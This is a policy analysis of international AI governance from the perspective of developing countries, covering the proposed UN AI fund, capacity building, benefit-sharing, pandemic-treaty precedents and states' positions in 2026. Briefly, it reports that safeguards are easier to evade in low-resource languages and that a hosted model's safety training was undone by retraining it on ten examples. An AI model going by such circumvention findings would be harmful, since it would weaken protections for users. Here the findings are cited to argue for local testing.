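In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, which he called "less than 1%" of one technology company's annual revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). That is true only of the few companies with revenue above $300 billion. In April the G77 complained that the draft plan for the Dialogue did not mention the fund. On 23 November, a report from the UN's news service, carried by allAfrica, still described the fund as something Guterres had proposed, and the next Secretary-General will have to raise the money.

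A network of national AI centres has made more progress. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* reports that 14 countries had nominated institutions by February. The network launched in Geneva on 5 July, the day before the Dialogue, with members from 19 countries and organisations. Fudan University, which hosts the Chinese member, reports that institutions from China, India and Senegal led the preparations, and that the signatories included centres from Brazil, Ethiopia, Germany, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the African Union. The members plan to develop courses and widen the use of open computing and data infrastructure. Germany was the only traditional Western donor with a centre that signed that day, so the network depends heavily on developing countries helping each other.

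Other money is bypassing the UN fund. The African Development Bank and the UN's development programme began implementing their AI 10 Billion Initiative in October, starting with five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). The Kigali summit in April 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion African AI fund. The 2025 United Nations report warned that several such announcements gave no clear source of money. Even if the Kigali fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

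Xinhua reported that participants at the Bridgetown summit in November asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South and proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome.

The G77 is the fund's main supporter among governments. The Congolese foreign minister supported the same case when he or she rejected the role of "mere users", but this was not a pledge to any fund. Governments that oppose a voluntary fund can decline to pay into it without campaigning against it. The United States closed its aid agency in 2025, and Britain, France and Germany have also cut their aid budgets. Washington is wary of the UN's whole AI programme. In February 2026 it was one of two countries that voted against the members of the Scientific Panel. According to the South Centre, 117 countries approved them.

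### What $3 billion could buy

The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked developing or small island states. If they shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million for two to four years. By comparison, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that an AI data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs $50 billion to $60 billion.

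A single training run costs much less than that. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the example size used earlier, would take about 40,000 H100 chips two months, or some 58 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 to $3 an hour each would cost about $120 million to $175 million. The largest current runs cost more.

| Item | Approximate cost | Relative to a $3 billion fund |
|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt AI data centre, with chips | $50–60 billion | 17 to 20 times as much |
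| Hardware of xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips, early 2025 | $7 billion | More than twice as much |
| OpenAI's research computing in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate | $5 billion | 1.7 times as much |
| One run of 10²⁶ operations on rented chips | $120–175 million | 4 to 6 per cent |
| Equal share for each of 92 countries | $33 million | About 1 per cent |

The fund could pay for several runs of that size but not for a competitive AI company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work, and only a small part for the final training of the models it released. A consortium of poor countries that spent its whole allocation on one large run would have no money for the experiments that make such a run succeed, or for a second model when the first became outdated.

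$33 million would achieve much more on a smaller project. A third of it would buy about 350 H100s at the price that Scher and colleagues used, not counting the cost of a building and electricity. These chips could run more than 20 copies of a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, enough for many hospitals and ministries, or adapt existing models to local languages. The same chips would take about 19 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Another $10 million would pay 50 specialists $50,000 a year for four years.

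A cluster of 350 chips would also be far larger than the 16 chips the Scher draft allows outside monitored sites, and could train a model up to the draft's upper threshold in a little over two months. Capacity building would therefore create new sites to inspect. The early IAEA similarly inspected mainly what it had supplied. The fund could make monitoring a condition of its grants, which would cost little while the centres were being built. But unless the United States and China also opened their data centres to inspection, the poorest countries would be the first to accept it.

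### A duty to pay

Some campaigners want funding to be obligatory, while the G77 accepts voluntary contributions. On 3 July 2026, two civil-society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum (45 organisations) and the Global South Alliance (26), called for "common but differentiated responsibilities" in AI cooperation, a phrase the G77's July statement does not use. They also called for corporate accountability, fairer data rules, public investment in computing and an end to exploitative AI practices (Association for Progressive Communications, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026).

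The principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" comes from environmental law. Governments agreed at the 1992 Rio summit that all states must protect the environment, but that richer ones should do more because they have caused more of the damage and have more money and technology. The UN climate convention of the same year obliges a list of developed countries to provide finance. By contrast, the NPT's inspection rules place the heavier duties on states without nuclear weapons.

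Southern civil society groups say the South supplies underpaid labour for training AI models, along with minerals, land, energy and water, while the gains go elsewhere. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) reports their further complaint that trade, tax and intellectual-property rules put developing countries at a disadvantage. The groups want global commitments to pay for "locally-led AI infrastructures and models in the South", as quoted in Lean's *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (2026). An earlier submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), called differentiated responsibilities a "ground norm", based partly on the need to redress past extraction. On this view the money is owed as compensation, so donors may not withdraw it when budgets are tight.

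It is hard to calculate a payment from the argument about past damage. Scientists can estimate how much carbon a country has emitted, but there is no comparable measure of what the United States owes Kenya because an AI company's contractor paid Kenyan workers badly. Labour law or a claim against the company would address that harm more directly.

The argument that countries should pay according to their means suits AI better, since researchers can at least estimate each country's computing power. A list of contributors copied from the climate convention would make Portugal pay but exempt China, which the convention treats as a developing country, even though the joint statement says that "a handful of US and Chinese" companies dominate AI. A list based on computing power would be fairer and would make China one of the largest contributors, but the G77 would find it awkward to propose in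 a statement it issues jointly with China.

Experience with the climate convention should also lower expectations about the money. Developed countries promised in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 and, according to the OECD, first did so in 2022. The US Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining a climate treaty that limited emissions only in developed countries, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Other countries could go ahead with Kyoto without it, but an AI treaty without the United States would leave out many of the leading developers.

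### Before controls or alongside them

The best safety argument for capacity building is that many governments cannot check the AI they already use. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in November that many countries lack the capacity to test models from elsewhere or prepare for incidents. He cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The Scientific Panel found in the report covered by The Next Web (2026) that companies run many of the existing safety assessments on their own products.

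Money for local testing would improve safety for everyone, because local testing can find dangers that developers miss. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel's November brief reported that users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in another language. Test sets written with native speakers would help find such failures, but a company in California has few native speakers of most African languages. The Global South Alliance's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026) asks for money for multilingual tests, independent audits and regional testing centres. The South Centre wants developing countries to be able to "test, evaluate and verify AI systems".

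Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, agreed at the Bridgetown summit that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of sale. A contract could grant that right, but Barbados would still need people who knew which banks and ministries used the model and how to keep them running without it.

There is less evidence that general capacity building produces effective regulators. The UN's financing report states that more than 87 per cent of officials who graduated from a German training programme implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. It doesn't compare them with officials who did not take the course, and governments may have sent people who were already working on a strategy. A strategy can also be a plan for economic growth that contains no enforceable rules.

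Whether a country needs to build capacity before it can comply depends on the rule. A state with no large data centres could accept a cap on frontier training immediately, because it has nothing to measure or shut down. Reporting imports of large numbers of chips would take a few trained customs officials. Auditing an AI system that decides who gets a loan or a hospital bed takes specialists, whom many governments do not have. The argument for "capacity before compliance", the Indonesian minister's phrase, is therefore reasonable for audits but weak for a training cap.

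The demand for capacity has not yet delayed any binding international rules, because governments have not started to negotiate any at the UN. Gill described even Guterres's proposed framework as "not a treaty" and "not regulation". Some of those who ask for money also want rules. The two civil-society coalitions demand a global moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, including spyware, social scoring and autonomous weapons, but they do not ask for a limit on training frontier models.

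The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is the best precedent for combining money with controls. China and India stayed out at first, partly because of the cost of switching to other chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund, with compulsory contributions from industrialised countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying with a binding timetable. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million to be added if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. AI negotiators would have a harder task, because substitutes for the chemicals were becoming available, while a country that gives up training frontier models cannot buy an equivalent.

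The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, shows how to stop a lack of capacity from becoming a permanent excuse. Each developing country sorts the agreement's customs reforms into those it will carry out at once, those it will carry out later, and those for which it needs both time and outside help. It must then set dates for the delayed reforms, and donors report the help they are giving. A country that will miss a date must ask for more time and explain why.

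An AI treaty could apply a training cap and chip reporting from the start, but give poorer countries until a fixed later date to meet its requirements for audits and incident response. Guterres's proposed grants could fit such a schedule, since he wants to tie some payments to results, but the milestones he suggests concern strategies, trained staff and computing power. Donors who want safety improvements in return for their money would have to add milestones such as a working test laboratory or an incident team. Recipients would have good reason to insist that the money arrive before the deadline.

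## The demand for access and benefit-sharing

Even a country with trained officials and a small cluster of chips would depend on foreign companies for the best models. Developing states therefore ask for benefit-sharing in addition to capacity building. Benefit-sharing means rules under which holders of a technology share some of its products, use or income. The South Centre told the Global Dialogue in July 2026 that access without the capability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion". The Dialogue's co-chairs noted an emerging agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

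People who favour benefit-sharing want different things from it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three motives: growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and leading states' wish to win partners or compliance. These motives can conflict. Cheap access to an American model, for example, might raise incomes in Ghana while making the country more dependent on an American company.

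### What states could share

| Item | Who would pay | Can the supplier take it back? | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Governments, donors or cloud companies | Cloud time yes, delivered chips hardly | Someone trains a dangerous model |
| Data | Collectors of the data, or developers through fees | No, once others have copied it | Loss of privacy |
| Use of hosted models | Developers through discounts, or donors | Yes, at any moment | Dependence on a foreign supplier |
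| Model weights | Developers, in lost sales | No | Users remove the safeguards |
| Know-how | Developers, in lost trade secrets | No | Limits on compute stop working |
| Income | Companies or their home country's taxpayers | Future payments only | Officials divert the money |

A supplier can share compute by handing over chips or by granting time on machines it keeps. Dennis and colleagues see advantages in cloud time, because a poor country does not have to buy hardware and can use more or less computing as its needs change. The recipient could train small models, adapt existing ones or run them for the public. The cloud company could also watch for signs of a large training run.

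**Data.** The largest known training sets in early 2025 held more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Dennis and colleagues equate to about 128 million books. Open datasets help those who can't collect that much. Aya, from the Canadian company Cohere, covers dozens of neglected languages. But an open Swahili dataset is as useful to a laboratory in California as to one in Nairobi, and the California laboratory has more chips to train on it. A data trust would deal with this by licensing the data to developers and collecting a percentage of their revenue.

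The South Centre wants governments to treat national training data as a "sovereign resource". Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, asks the Panel to work out how much value companies extract from developing countries' data. Danish works at the South Centre but writes in a personal capacity. This value would be hard to calculate, because removing any one country's text would probably change a large model very little. Another drawback of national ownership is that a government could sell its citizens' medical records.

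**Use of hosted models.** In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, which over a year came to at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. A software developer making moderate use of a leading model would spend about $18 a month, or 17 per cent of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as streaming services do, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Donors could subsidise access, as they do with vaccines. Existing sums are tiny. The US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million of finance for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023.

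Prices also fall without any treaty. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 280-fold drop in two years in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. A promise of cheap access to today's models would therefore give recipients little they could not get by waiting. To be worth a concession, the promise would have to cover each year's best models. A discount would also do nothing for the roughly one-third of the world's people who lack reliable internet access.

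A government with a model's weights can run and adapt the model without anyone's permission. Instead of publishing the weights, the developer could give a ministry a copy to run in a guarded building. Fewer people could then misuse the model than if the weights were public, but each copy would add a place from which they could be stolen. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District who teaches public servants about AI, considers open weights one of the main ways the global South can expand its AI capacity. He also accepts that their equalising potential and their security risks are "inseparable".

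Developers seldom publish all the know-how that someone else would need to repeat a training run. The South Centre wants governments to make technology transfer compulsory. World Trade Organization rules oblige developed countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but they do not oblige the companies to transfer it. Developing countries also lose much know-how when researchers emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

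Know-how is the hardest benefit to share under a nonproliferation regime. A treaty that restricted research, as the Scher draft does, could hardly require American companies to teach their methods to Indian engineers while forbidding both groups to improve those methods.

Sharing income from AI does not spread dangerous capabilities, and recipients can spend the money on whatever they need most. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, so they would pay nothing in an ordinary year. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to a nonprofit, but it dropped the cap in 2025, when the excess had begun to look substantial. Governments could instead tax AI profits and spend more on aid. Voters in donor countries may not agree to this, since only five of 31 donors exceeded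 the UN's aid target in 2023. A public fund that owned shares in AI companies and paid out the dividends would depend less on donors' yearly decisions, but somebody would have to buy the shares.

### One per cent of ten gigawatts

Suppose, hypothetically, that AI data centres draw 10 gigawatts of power and a treaty reserves 1 per cent of it for the 134 states on the G77's membership list. The reserve would be 100 megawatts, or about 0.75 megawatts per state.

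One H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. If servers, networking and cooling double that to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, each state gets about 530 chips, and all the states together get about 71,000. The table shows how long a training run would take at the speed assumed in earlier sections. Two rows are markers in EU rules that Gomes describes.

| Size of run, in operations | One state's 530 chips | All 71,000 chips in one place |
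|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (EU's rough marker for a general-purpose model) | 5 days | 50 minutes |
| 10²⁴ (upper threshold in the Scher draft) | 6 to 7 weeks | 8 hours |
| 4 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-R1) | 6 months | 33 hours |
| 10²⁵ (EU presumes "systemic risk" above this) | 15 months | 3 to 4 days |
| 10²⁶ (the example run used earlier) | 12 years | 5 weeks |

If the states pooled the 1 per cent, it would be enough for a serious frontier project. Divided up, it would give each state a modest national facility, far more useful for running models than for training them. A state's 530 chips would hold 33 copies of DeepSeek-R1. If each copy produced 5,000 tokens a second and an answer took 3,000 tokens, they could give nearly 5 million answers a day, roughly one for every twelve Kenyans or one for every 300 Indians.

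Equal shares would be hard to defend, since Nauru, with about 12,000 people, would get as many chips as India. Dividing by population would send much of the reserve to China, which the G77 lists as a member. American export controls are meant to keep such chips out of China. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the chips' owners would also forgo between $1.2 billion and $1.9 billion a year in rent. About two years of lost rent would equal the whole fund Guterres hopes to raise.

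### Access in return for restraint

The NPT offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons, and several AI proposals have the same structure. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the United States could lead a new version of Atoms for Peace, the 1953 programme under which it shared civilian nuclear technology. States that joined would get access to AI in return for following safety rules and not passing high-risk models to outsiders.

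*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a harsher variant in which an international body certifies states that meet its standards, and certified states must restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Uncertified states could lose ordinary trade they have now, as well as missing out on a bonus.

A developing state benefits from a benefit-sharing deal only if it gets more than it would have had without one. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could impose controls on technology that would have spread through the market, then offer to relax them in exchange for concessions. If a treaty restricted chips that India can already buy and then restored access with conditions, that access would not be a benefit. Negotiators could guard against this by setting a baseline date and counting only access beyond what trade provided at that date as a shared benefit.

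The conditions can also defeat the purpose of access. A supplier may insist on monitoring how a recipient uses its chips, but the recipient may have wanted them so that it would not have to answer to a foreign supplier. Dennis and colleagues call this a "fundamental tension" and use the NPT to illustrate how safety restrictions can turn into lasting inequality. The only remedy they offer is to give recipients a part in designing the scheme.

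Supporters of attaching conditions to AI access have a good argument where the risk is shared. A state that receives powerful AI and ignores the safety rules endangers its neighbours as well as its suppliers, so the neighbours also have an interest in the conditions. That shared interest justifies rules on security and misuse. Suppliers will also be tempted to tie access to UN votes or to a ban on buying from China, which it doesn't justify.

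### Access as a right

The South Centre wants compulsory technology transfer, support for open-source AI, and "interoperability, not uniformity" in regulation, so that national rules can differ as long as systems work together. It attaches no duty of restraint to these requests. Jahangir and Hendrix report that at the General Assembly in September 2026, Bangladeshi Prime Minister Tarique Rahman asked for technology transfer and affordable access, and South Korean President Lee Jae Myung proposed a Global AI Hub so that nobody would be "excluded from the fundamental benefits of AI".

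One argument for a right to access is that everyone bears some of the risk from AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also describes a more commercial argument, in which benefit-sharing is payment for something a country supplies. Its example is the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement under which users of a country's plants, animals or microbes share the proceeds with that country. By this reasoning, Congo would have a claim to AI's benefits for its cobalt, and Kenya for its workers' data labelling. The risk argument also covers countries that supply nothing, but it supports protection or compensation more strongly than access to the technology that causes the risk.

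A right also needs someone with a duty to fulfil it. Danish asks the Scientific Panel to examine existing benefit-sharing mechanisms, judge whether the world needs new ones, and help governments develop indicators to track progress. This is a sensible place to start, because a state can't complain of a broken promise until someone has defined what the promise requires. An indicator might be the price of a leading model relative to local wages, or the number of months between its release in California and its release in Dhaka.

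Some critics doubt that greater access to AI is always good. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* objects to the assumption that it is "inherently desirable", and asks which companies and investors gain when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. A ministry that replaces caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot gains access to AI but provides a worse service. This is a reason to let countries choose which benefits they receive, and money gives them the widest choice.

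### Shared facilities

Garcia, the Brazilian diplomat, wants countries to share supercomputers that operate "under multilateral jurisdiction", with a partnership of governments and companies giving experts from developing countries access to them. His programmes for the peaceful uses of AI would also support local ownership of research and apply AI in poor countries. He doesn't specify a budget, voting rule or site. But the legal idea is useful, because a facility that belongs to an international organisation could enjoy immunity from its host's export orders. The host would then have to breach the host agreement to impose a directive like the one that cut off Fable.

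Many people call such a facility a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they mean different things by it. The civil-society coalitions whose July 2026 statement CADE summarises want public computing, with a central hub serving a network of research centres and admitting innovators from developing countries. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a treaty organisation that would build advanced AI safely and share the benefits among its members. The organisation would pick its staff for expertise and security as well as nationality, and might have to be more selective about who participates because of fears of misuse. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which could build models or buy them from companies, and would then distribute access to people the market serves poorly.

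The Collaborative looks the most practical of these for developing states. It needs no new frontier laboratory, and a joint buyer could bargain for lower prices and longer notice before access was cut off. Garcia's supercomputers would give researchers more freedom. The consortium would offer a share in frontier AI, but only to countries it admitted, and the largest contributors would probably choose them.

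An AI institution modeled on CERN could admit developing states without giving them a vote. CERN's full members are nearly all European, and each has one vote on its council. India, Pakistan and Brazil are associate members, which pay less and have no vote.

### What happened to the pandemic agreement

Governments have been negotiating a comparable bargain for pandemics. Countries where a dangerous germ appears would quickly share samples and genetic data, and drug companies would share the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to World Health Organization (WHO) laboratories after a foreign company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians probably could not afford. WHO members agreed on such a bargain for influenza in 2011, but it did not cover Covid-19, and rich countries bought up most of the early vaccines during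 that pandemic.

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and the WHO describes it as legally binding. Participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their output available to the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But negotiators left the working rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and governments cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex.

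Member states missed the deadline. WHO (2026) reported that, after an extension in March, they announced on 1 May 2026 that they needed more time. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. According to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits after two weeks of talks in November.

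*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists the issues that still divided governments in September: which germs the system covers, what a country must do when it finds one, which laboratories and databases it includes, and to whom an advisory group reports. These issues determine who owes what. The databases matter most because a company can design a vaccine from a genetic sequence without ever handling the germ. If anyone can download the sequence anonymously, nobody can make the company sign a contract first. Many developing countries have wanted users to register and accept terms. Countries with large drug industries fear that this would slow research and deter companies.

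Some delegations told Ramakrishnan that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. But one of the agreement's original negotiators warned that month against losing momentum, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

AI negotiators would also face the database problem, because users can copy training data and model weights without signing anything. Their task would be harder in two other ways. A shared AI model may be both the benefit and the danger, whereas a dose of vaccine can't start an epidemic. And a state that has promised not to train large models has already made its main concession, while countries with new germs will always have something drug companies need.

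Developing states might still copy the pandemic agreement's rule that it cannot take effect before its annex is ready, which prevents rich countries from getting their side of the bargain first. An AI treaty could likewise delay its cap on training until members had settled the rules on access. Anyone who expects dangerous systems within a few years would find such a delay alarming, and the pandemic talks suggest it could last years.

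### Whether a promise to share would hold

Suppose Brazil agrees not to train models above a threshold and gets access to the best foreign ones in return. Inspectors can confirm from the first day that Brazil is complying, but the suppliers have to keep their side of the deal for decades. After five years, Brazil's best engineers have moved abroad or into other work, its chips are old, and its hospitals and tax office run on the foreign models. If a supplier then doubles the price or demands a favour, Brazil could withdraw from the treaty, but it would need years to rebuild what it gave up. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side makes a commitment it can't easily reverse and the other side can then change the terms.

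Dennis and colleagues also warn that shared access can begin on good terms and later become a means of pressure. They add that international promises often cannot be enforced, and that rich countries' record on aid gives recipients reason to be sceptical. Article IV of the NPT has had much the same weakness.

One remedy is automatic release, in which an AI treaty would lift the cap for a state that had lost its promised access. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial precedent. A developing country that can't meet its obligations because promised money or technology has not come may notify the other parties, and they may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the matter. Automatic release would protect India, which might train large models once the cap was lifted, but it would do nothing for Chad, which could not. It also fits badly with the reason for the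 cap. If a large training run could cause a catastrophe, an Indian run would be just as dangerous after the United States broke its commitment to provide access.

Deposits like the IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan would work better. Voluntary contributions paid for the reserve, and the IAEA can sell fuel from it to a member whose normal supply fails in exceptional circumstances. The buyer must be in good standing on safeguards but need not give up enriching uranium. An AI agency could similarly hold chips and copies of model weights, and run the models for any compliant state whose supplier had cut it off. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa abstained when the IAEA's Board approved the fuel reserve in 2010. Developing states worried at the time that such schemes would become an argument against national enrichment, and they would probably have the same worry about an AI reserve.

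Contracts with companies could also help, since governments don't own the models. Under the 2011 influenza system, vaccine makers that receive samples sign legally binding contracts with the WHO that reserve part of their future output. No influenza pandemic has tested these contracts yet.

All these devices work best for things that already exist. An agency can store chips, money and this year's weights, but not a model that a company has not trained yet, and a state that gives up building its own models most needs access to future ones. A treaty could oblige developers to deposit each new model on release, but it could not stop them from delaying the release or keeping their best model for internal use. A state with real prospects of building its own models therefore has another reason to insist on an expiry date.

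### Whether access can spread without the danger

Developing states could get most of what they want from AI with little security risk. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and narrow applications for health, farming and public services. A model that reads chest X-rays, for example, is of little use to someone planning a cyberattack. Such projects would do much more for growth than for self-determination, because others would still decide what to build.

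General-purpose models are harder to share safely. A developer that hosts one can filter requests and close an abuser's account, but this doesn't remove the risk if customers are allowed to retrain the model, as many local developers would want to. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024), who undid the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers can screen retraining requests more strictly than OpenAI did then, but they can't screen how others retrain a model once its weights are published.

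Gomes proposes moving the safeguards into the hardware. Chips would record what they run, give inspectors proof of it and block large jobs that nobody had approved, and an institution somewhat like the IAEA would oversee the system. Weights could then circulate widely. He argues that restricting access without offering such an alternative would push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services. There is some evidence of smuggling, since US prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. But the older chips already in use lack these controls, and small models run on ordinary computers. The scheme would also place a foreign-designed monitor inside every recipient's machines.

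A time lag is a simpler compromise. Developers could publish a model's weights a year or two after its release, once defenders have had time to prepare. This works only while the older models are harmless. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous two years later, so each model would need a test of its absolute capability before its weights were published, however advanced newer models had become.

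Wider access could also increase competition. Dennis and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that sharing technology with a country slightly behind may encourage it to race. This could apply to China and perhaps one day to India, but hardly to Bangladesh, which would remain far behind even with a subsidised model.

Cybersecurity is the hardest case because defenders need the dangerous capability itself. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software is as useful to thieves as it is to the bank. Dennis and colleagues say leading states have a selfish reason to share defensive tools, since attacks cross borders. Washington put American organisations first when it restored access to Mythos, but a treaty could let every country nominate its national incident response team and a few critical operators for access, with the same security checks for all of them. Bangladesh's central bank,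 which lost $81 million to hackers in 2016, would have at least as good a claim to such a model as an American bank.

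## Disagreements among developing states and rival offers

Nearly all developing states want more AI capacity and better access, but they disagree about whether anyone should restrain AI development and whose help to accept. In the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, Türkiye, Argentina and Nigeria gave very different answers on consecutive days.

### Nigeria, Argentina and Türkiye

Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, reading a statement from President Bola Tinubu, refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia". The full text, in Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), compares AI to a knife, which an attacker can use to kill and a surgeon can use to save a life, and argues that AI's effects likewise depend on the purposes and judgement of its users. Shettima added that much of the anxiety about AI reflects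 distrust among countries.

The knife analogy supports rules on how people use AI, but it doesn't address systems that act against their users' wishes, which knives can't do. It also fits badly with a later passage of the speech, which says that cyberattacks exploit gaps between national responses and that no country can fully protect itself alone. Nigeria had also signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Shettima named no treaty or agency, so his remark is better read as a complaint about the tone of the debate than as a rejection of any particular rule.

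Nigeria does not object to strong international bodies in general. In the same speech, it demanded at least two permanent African seats on the Security Council, with a veto for as long as the veto exists, and said the world cannot remain "captive to the distribution of power in 1945". Araújo Castro made much the same complaint about the UN Charter. If Nigeria had a veto, it might think differently about letting the Council enforce AI rules.

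Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objects to any government control of AI innovation. He told the Assembly on 23 September that giving governments this power means granting some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix). The G77 also complains about control by a few, but it mainly means control by technology companies, whereas Milei means control by regulators. By his reasoning, an international agency would be worse than a national one because developers who disliked its rules could not move to another country.

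Argentina hopes AI companies will move there. In a speech to the UN, President Milei promised not to regulate in advance and offered tax benefits and limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026) reports that Argentines were then debating a bill to create "non-human" corporations. Perfil's *Milei cuestionó los controles a la IA* (2026) connects the speech to that bill and to the "Súper RIGI", an enlarged version of Argentina's incentive scheme for large investments. This policy may well attract investment, but neighbouring countries would bear part of the risk. If an agent run by an Argentine company hacked a bank in Uruguay, limited liability could prevent the bank from recovering most of its losses.

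President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye, by contrast, said on 22 September that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention. A convention would give every state a part in the drafting, which is what Mottley of Barbados wants. But it could contain anything from a list of human rights duties to a ban on large training runs, so Erdoğan's proposal leaves open who could build what. Türkiye and Argentina disagree despite belonging to the same export control groups, so membership evidently doesn't determine a government's position on AI.

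### The Finnish-Norwegian appeal

The day before Erdoğan spoke, his foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, had backed an appeal for control of frontier AI. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the appeal on 21 September. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes a club of Western leaders whose push for global controls echoes the early nuclear treaties. Støre recruited Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, by text message, and Carney agreed within ten minutes.

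The text is much milder than a nuclear treaty. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
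- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Crossing a threshold would therefore lead to a meeting, but the appeal doesn't say what the meeting could decide. The appeal proposes no cap on training, no chip controls and no separate class of states, and it says oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. A developing state gives up nothing by signing. But an institution with thresholds and verification would have two components of a nonproliferation regime, and governments could add limits later. Støre goes a little further than the text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), where he says that development of the most advanced models must proceed at a speed that lets people keep control of them.

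The 22 initial backers came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Five of the countries belong to the G77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye are outside the bloc, though many people would count them as developing countries too. Three of the five G77 members are rich, and the list doesn't include China or any of the bloc's largest members (India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil). The United States, Britain and France were also missing. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, so the appeal had hardly spread by then.

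A government missing from the launch list did not necessarily refuse to join, because Støre and Stubb may not have approached everyone. India and Brazil were willing to sign other texts with some of the same partners. Jahangir and Hendrix report that both signed a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform with the EU, Kenya, Australia and Canada. Brazil was also concerned about frontier AI. Lula warned the Assembly of "a race with no ethical boundaries" and accused a few technology companies of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

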